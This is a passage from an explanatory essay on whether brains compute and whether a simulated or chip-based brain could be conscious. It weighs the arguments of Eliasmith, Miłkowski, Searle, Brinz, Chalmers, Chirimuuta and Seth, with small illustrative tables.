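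They accept that a simulation can approximate an organism, and they say that their account needs no new laws of physics. A Turing machine might therefore still be able to simulate an animal without a list of what might be relevant to it. The program would need only the physical state of the animal and its surroundings, and computable laws for how they change. A weather program likewise needs no list of every possible storm, because storms form as it calculates the movement of the air. If the relevant physics is computable, a simulated animal could similarly respond to a new opportunity that nobody had thought of beforehand.

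## What a mapping would and would not explain about the mind

Suppose researchers showed that a brain process implements a particular Turing machine by defining its states in advance, finding its memory and control part, and confirming its transitions by changing the states directly. They would then know a good deal about how that process works. They would know much less if they had shown only that some Turing machine could match the brain's inputs and outputs. Neither finding would show whether another machine running the same computation would have a mind.

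### What equivalence leaves out

Equivalence in outputs ignores speed, which can matter a great deal to an animal. Eliasmith imagines two machines that tell friends from foes, one in less than a second and the other in nearly ten minutes. The slower one may never finish if a foe is close by. Likewise, a machine that moves a glove through all the right positions too slowly misses the ball.

We could repair the definition by counting two outputs as the same only if they also arrive at the same time. But a machine's speed depends on its materials and construction, so we could no longer describe what it computes without considering how it is built.

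Eliasmith also appeals to a theorem by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. One computer can run another's programs using an emulator, a program that imitates the other machine. Kolmogorov proved that the emulator adds at most a fixed amount to any program's length, which is negligible for very long programs but can be large relative to short ones. The theorem supports less than Eliasmith claims, because it concerns program length and he uses it to draw conclusions about speed, though his point about speed does not need the theorem.

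His other complaint is that equivalence is both too hard and too easy to find. Suppose someone builds two versions of the eight-rule adder from the first section, one out of water pipes and one out of silicon. A researcher who started from their molecules would get two enormous and different rule tables, and might never discover the four states the machines share. But with enough freedom to group physical states, the same researcher could match either adder to a third machine that runs a randomly chosen table.

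The earlier conditions on implementation deal with the false match, because the labels that make the third machine look like an adder would probably fail on the next sum. The conditions do not help the researcher find the four real states, which is the harder problem with a brain.

### Describing the brain as a control system

Eliasmith (2010), in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, accepts that the brain has a Turing machine description, because noise limits how much information its states can carry. He argues that it is a poor description, because a good one should correspond simply to the data, divide the brain into useful parts, account for its variability, and let researchers predict what will happen when they intervene.

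Standard models of a single neuron use quantities such as the capacitance and resistance of its membrane, which an experimenter can measure and often change. A state table for the same neuron would reveal little about its mechanisms. The division into tape and rule table also does not correspond to any known division of the cortex, and typical computational descriptions ignore noise.

Eliasmith prefers control theory, the mathematics engineers use to design devices such as autopilots. It divides a system into a controller and the thing it controls, called the plant. For the brain, the motor system is a controller, the body is the plant, and the senses provide feedback on how far the body is from its goal.

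For example, suppose a hand is 10 centimetres short of a cup, and the brain corrects its position every tenth of a second. The table gives the remaining distance in centimetres, with a minus sign if the hand has gone past the cup.

| Seconds | Corrects half the error, no delay | Corrects half the error, senses one step late | Corrects the whole error, senses one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
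| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | −1.25 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 10 |

The first hand approaches the cup smoothly, the second overshoots and then settles, and the third swings back and forth forever. All three controllers have the same goal, so these differences can't be predicted from the goal alone. The size of the correction and the delay do predict them, and a neuroscientist could look for both.

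Eliasmith reports that he and others have used this approach to model hearing in barn owls, navigation in rodents, swimming in zebrafish and a test of human reasoning. Control theory uses the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how quantities change over time. But he rejects a school of psychology that applies this mathematics to a few abstract variables, because nobody can tell which parts of the brain the variables stand for. He similarly criticizes purely statistical models. One predicts how people misjudge speed when contrast is low, an effect that helps explain why drivers tend to speed up in fog, but it explains little about the mechanism.

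The brain could be computable even if control theory describes it best, since digital computers can run control-theoretic models. It is also not clear that control theory should come first everywhere. When a person works through a rule table on paper, an observer can read the next mark straight from the table. Predicting it from equations for the person's neurons and muscles would take a very long calculation, if it could be done at all. The computational description is hard to improve on in this case, although Eliasmith regards such descriptions as stepping stones to control-theoretic ones.

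### What a specific computation predicts

Defenders of computationalism reply that their explanations never relied on Turing equivalence alone. Miłkowski (2018), in *Objections to Computationalism*, defines computationalism as the view that the brain is an information-processing mechanism and that cognition requires information processing. He agrees that the steps of a Turing machine have no duration, but he points out that physical computers run in real time and argues that an explanation of cognition needs a model of the causal processes that actually occur. He adds that such models differ from metaphors because researchers can test and reject them.

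The two machines for adding blocks of 1s, described earlier, show how such a test could work. The first machine takes longer when either block is longer, while the second machine takes longer only when the first block is longer.

| Sum | First adder | Second adder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 14 steps | 3 steps |
| 2 + 30 | 68 steps | 3 steps |
| 20 + 3 | 50 steps | 21 steps |

Someone could tell which of the two methods an unknown adding machine used by lengthening the second number and measuring whether the machine takes longer. Its answers would not reveal the method, because both methods add correctly.

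Psychologists have used the same reasoning with people. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise between one and six digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Each extra memorised digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. This fits a search that checks every digit one by one before answering. If people stopped at a match, they would check only about half the list on average before a yes, so the time for yes answers would rise about half as fast. Later researchers showed that some parallel processes could produce the same times, so the experiment counted against a one-by-one search that stops at a match but did not prove that people check the whole list one by one.

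This is a good defence of particular computational models, but it does less to support the general claim that the brain computes. Miłkowski defines information processing so broadly that, as he notes, all physical causation involves it, so almost nothing could show that the brain does not process information. He answers that brains carry out specific kinds of computation and that computational descriptions are not arbitrary. If they were, nobody would buy a new computer, because they could ascribe new software to the old one. Whichever specific model survives testing then provides the explanation.

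### Storms and calculators

A computation could explain how a mind works without producing one. Searle argued that a computer simulation of a brain would not produce a mind, just as a simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on the causal roles of a system's states and not on what the system is made of, reply that simulating some things does reproduce them. For example, a program that simulates a calculator really does add 2 + 2 when someone enters it.

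Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain why a simulated storm is not wet but simulated addition is real addition. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and its physical construction. A simulation keeps the mathematical relationships but not the material. Wetness depends on the material, so the simulated storm lacks it, whereas addition depends only on the function or the algorithm. The same distinction explains why digital money is real money but a simulated curry cannot feed anyone.

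They conclude that the argument about storms is circular because it already assumes which level the mind depends on, the question it is supposed to settle. The calculator example is circular too if someone offers it as proof that a simulated mind would be real.

The reply also depends on which features of the calculator a simulation preserves. A lookup table could give the right sums without following any method of addition. But many functionalists think a mind depends on the algorithm as well as the outputs. In their view, a program that reproduced the right internal steps would have a person's mind, but one that merely matched that person's every remark might not.

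### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) exactly defines simulation and duplication. Every scientific model combines some mathematics with an account of what the variables measure and which physical processes the rules describe. A simulation shares only the mathematics with its target, while a duplicate must also have the same relevant measurable properties and work by the same relevant processes.

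Brinz illustrates this with a simple model of a forest fire. Each square in a grid is empty or contains either a healthy tree or a burning one. At each step, a healthy tree next to a burning one catches fire, and a square with a burning tree becomes empty.

| System | Has parts that burn | Fire spreads by heat |
|---|---|---|
| Program on a laptop | No | No |
| Candles on a chessboard, which students light and remove by the rules | Yes | No |
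| Matches close enough to light one another | Yes | Yes |

All three simulate the fire, but only the matches duplicate it.

Brinz applies the same test to the brain, using a model of a million neurons and half a billion synapses that Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2008. They ran it on 60 ordinary processors, which simulated the neurons without duplicating them. A duplicate would need parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses, connected in the right way. It would also need spikes, moving ions, synapses that respond to dopamine and enzymes, and connections that change over short and long periods.

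Duplicating only the brain's computations would be easier, because the material would not matter. But Brinz still requires some physical quantity to vary in proportion to each variable in the model. Some neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of neural tissue, may meet this condition on a small scale. They use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, and this resistance can represent a synapse's strength.

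An ordinary digital computer does not meet the condition. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, the number 1 has seven bits set to 1, and the number 2 has only one. If a charged capacitor stands for each of those bits, doubling a synapse's strength from 1 to 2 reduces the number of charged capacitors from seven to one.

This is a real physical difference, but Brinz's definition makes it decisive by requiring proportional quantities. Accounts of implementation that require only the right pattern of causes may still count the digital machine as an implementation. Brinz objects that capacitors representing connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those representing unconnected ones. However, they are causally connected through the processor. If someone changed the stored value for one neuron, the program would change the values for its neighbours at the next update and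 leave the others alone.

Duplication also depends on which model we choose. A heart made of metal and ceramics duplicates a human heart as a pump, while one printed from human cells duplicates its anatomy but cannot pump blood. A chip might likewise duplicate a brain in one respect but lack whatever the brain's mind depends on. Brinz counts a machine of wooden levers, strings and pulleys as a duplicate of a tiny artificial neural network, though few people would say the machine has a mind.

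### Replacing neurons with chips

The best-known argument that the material does not matter rests on a thought experiment in which someone replaces a brain a little at a time. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses it to defend the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same conscious experiences. Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, which his combinatorial-state automata describe.

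1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person had the same functional organisation but no experiences.
2. We could get from the person to the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron would.
3. Along the way, the person's experience would either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could remove a whole field of experience, which would be unlike anything in the known laws of nature.
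5. If it faded, someone halfway through would see dull pink but sincerely report bright red, because the chips would keep all behaviour the same. This person would be rational and conscious yet wrong about nearly every experience.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon copy is probably conscious.

In a second thought experiment, someone switches a person back and forth between a brain circuit and a silicon backup. If the two produced different experiences, the colours the person saw could change repeatedly without the person noticing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe, but he presents both arguments as reasons for his principle rather than proofs.

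The fifth step is the weakest. The chips guarantee that the person's judgements will stay the same, whatever happens to the experience, so someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue would expect the person to misjudge it. Such an error would be strange, since ordinary people are usually right about such obvious features of their experience, but they have ordinary neurons rather than chips.

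The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects to the second step. In a 2024 book, she wrote that a perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it than like an electronic chip. In her 2026 paper *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, she points out that a spike usually ends in the release of chemicals, whose effects depend on the shapes of particular molecules. Most neuromorphic designs leave out this chemical signalling and imitate only the spikes.

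Chalmers allows for chemistry by giving the first chips small devices that detect and release molecules. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, he replaces the chemical link between them with a digital one. This works only if the digital link carries every relevant effect. Some transmitters also spread beyond the synapse to other neurons, so the chips would have to reproduce those effects too.

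Whether such a chip is feasible depends on how much detail it must simulate. The supercomputer in the earlier whole-brain estimate would need nearly 20,000 years to simulate one second of a single neuron molecule by molecule. A replacement chip could therefore work in real time only if a much simpler description of the neuron were enough.

A chip that replaced a neuron would not have to copy it perfectly. If the chip's responses varied as a real neuron's do, it would change the brain no more than ordinary noise does. In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built a silicon circuit that met a small part of this standard. It responded to an injected current with spikes like those of a neuron in the cortex, but this test covers only one kind of input and output.

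Chirimuuta also argues from energy use. A brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses about 2 million. She attributes much of the brain's efficiency to the way cells exploit the particular properties of their materials, which digital computers are designed not to depend on. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon build an electronic brain, but it does not refute Chalmers's principle, which concerns what would happen if the copy existed. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation.

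### From computability to consciousness

Even if a Turing machine can compute everything a brain does, it takes several more premises to conclude that a computer could be conscious.

1. A Turing machine can compute the relevant activity of the brain.
2. A machine that people could build can run this computation.
3. Running it preserves the brain's functional organisation.
4. That organisation is enough for consciousness.

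Chandaria and colleagues identify the first three as separate claims behind computational functionalism, the view that mental states depend on computational roles. The fourth is the functionalist part of that view, and the other three do not support it. One can reject any of the four and accept the rest.

| Premise | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Penrose's proposal that the brain uses uncomputable physics |
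| 2 | Chirimuuta's argument about chemistry and energy |
| 3 | Brinz's argument that digital simulations do not duplicate neural computations |
| 4 | The view that consciousness depends on life or on a particular material |

The second premise matters only for what people could build. If the other three are true, an impossibly slow simulation would still be conscious if it existed. The first premise need not hold for the whole brain, because some uncomputable detail of the brain's chemistry might make no difference to the organisation that matters. But if the fourth premise is false, even a perfect and practical simulation might have no experiences.

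To compare such views, Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels on which consciousness might depend: behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of causes, the living organism, and the organism together with its surroundings. They estimate the probability that a system is conscious by averaging its results on the five levels, giving more weight to the levels that seem more likely to matter. Suppose we were certain that a simulated brain met the first two and failed the other three. Someone who weighted the levels equally would put the probability at 40%, while someone who gave the last three 90% of the weight would put it at 10%, even if they agreed about everything the simulation did.

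*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates objections to computational functionalism from objections to consciousness in digital machines. For instance, someone might think that the right computation is enough for consciousness but that it has to be analog.

The brain may compute even if computation is not enough for consciousness. Miłkowski claims only that cognition requires computation. He traces the argument that computation cannot explain experience to Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined walking through a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. If that argument is sound, no other mechanism can explain experience either, including a chemical one.

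### Consciousness and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the fourth premise. He argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. His earlier book, *Being You* (2021), proposes that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating its state, and that emotions and the sense of self arise from this regulation. On this view, metabolism may be part of what makes experience possible, and a program that only represents metabolism would lack metabolism itself.

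Seth also argues that neurons are hard to separate from the rest of the living body. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* explains that some neurons interact directly with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too. This makes the simulation larger but does not make the brain uncomputable, because a program can calculate chemical reactions as well as spikes. To conclude that the simulation would lack consciousness, Seth needs the further claim that experience requires real metabolism, as wetness requires real water.

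The evidence for that claim is indirect. Every being we confidently regard as conscious is alive, but they also share other features, such as having evolved and having nervous systems made of cells. We cannot tell from these cases alone which features are necessary. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, a machine might have them without being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth concludes that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

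Replacing someone's neurons with chips would not settle the disagreement between Chalmers and Seth, even if it became possible. If the chips worked as Chalmers describes, the person would report the same vivid colours afterwards whichever of them was right.
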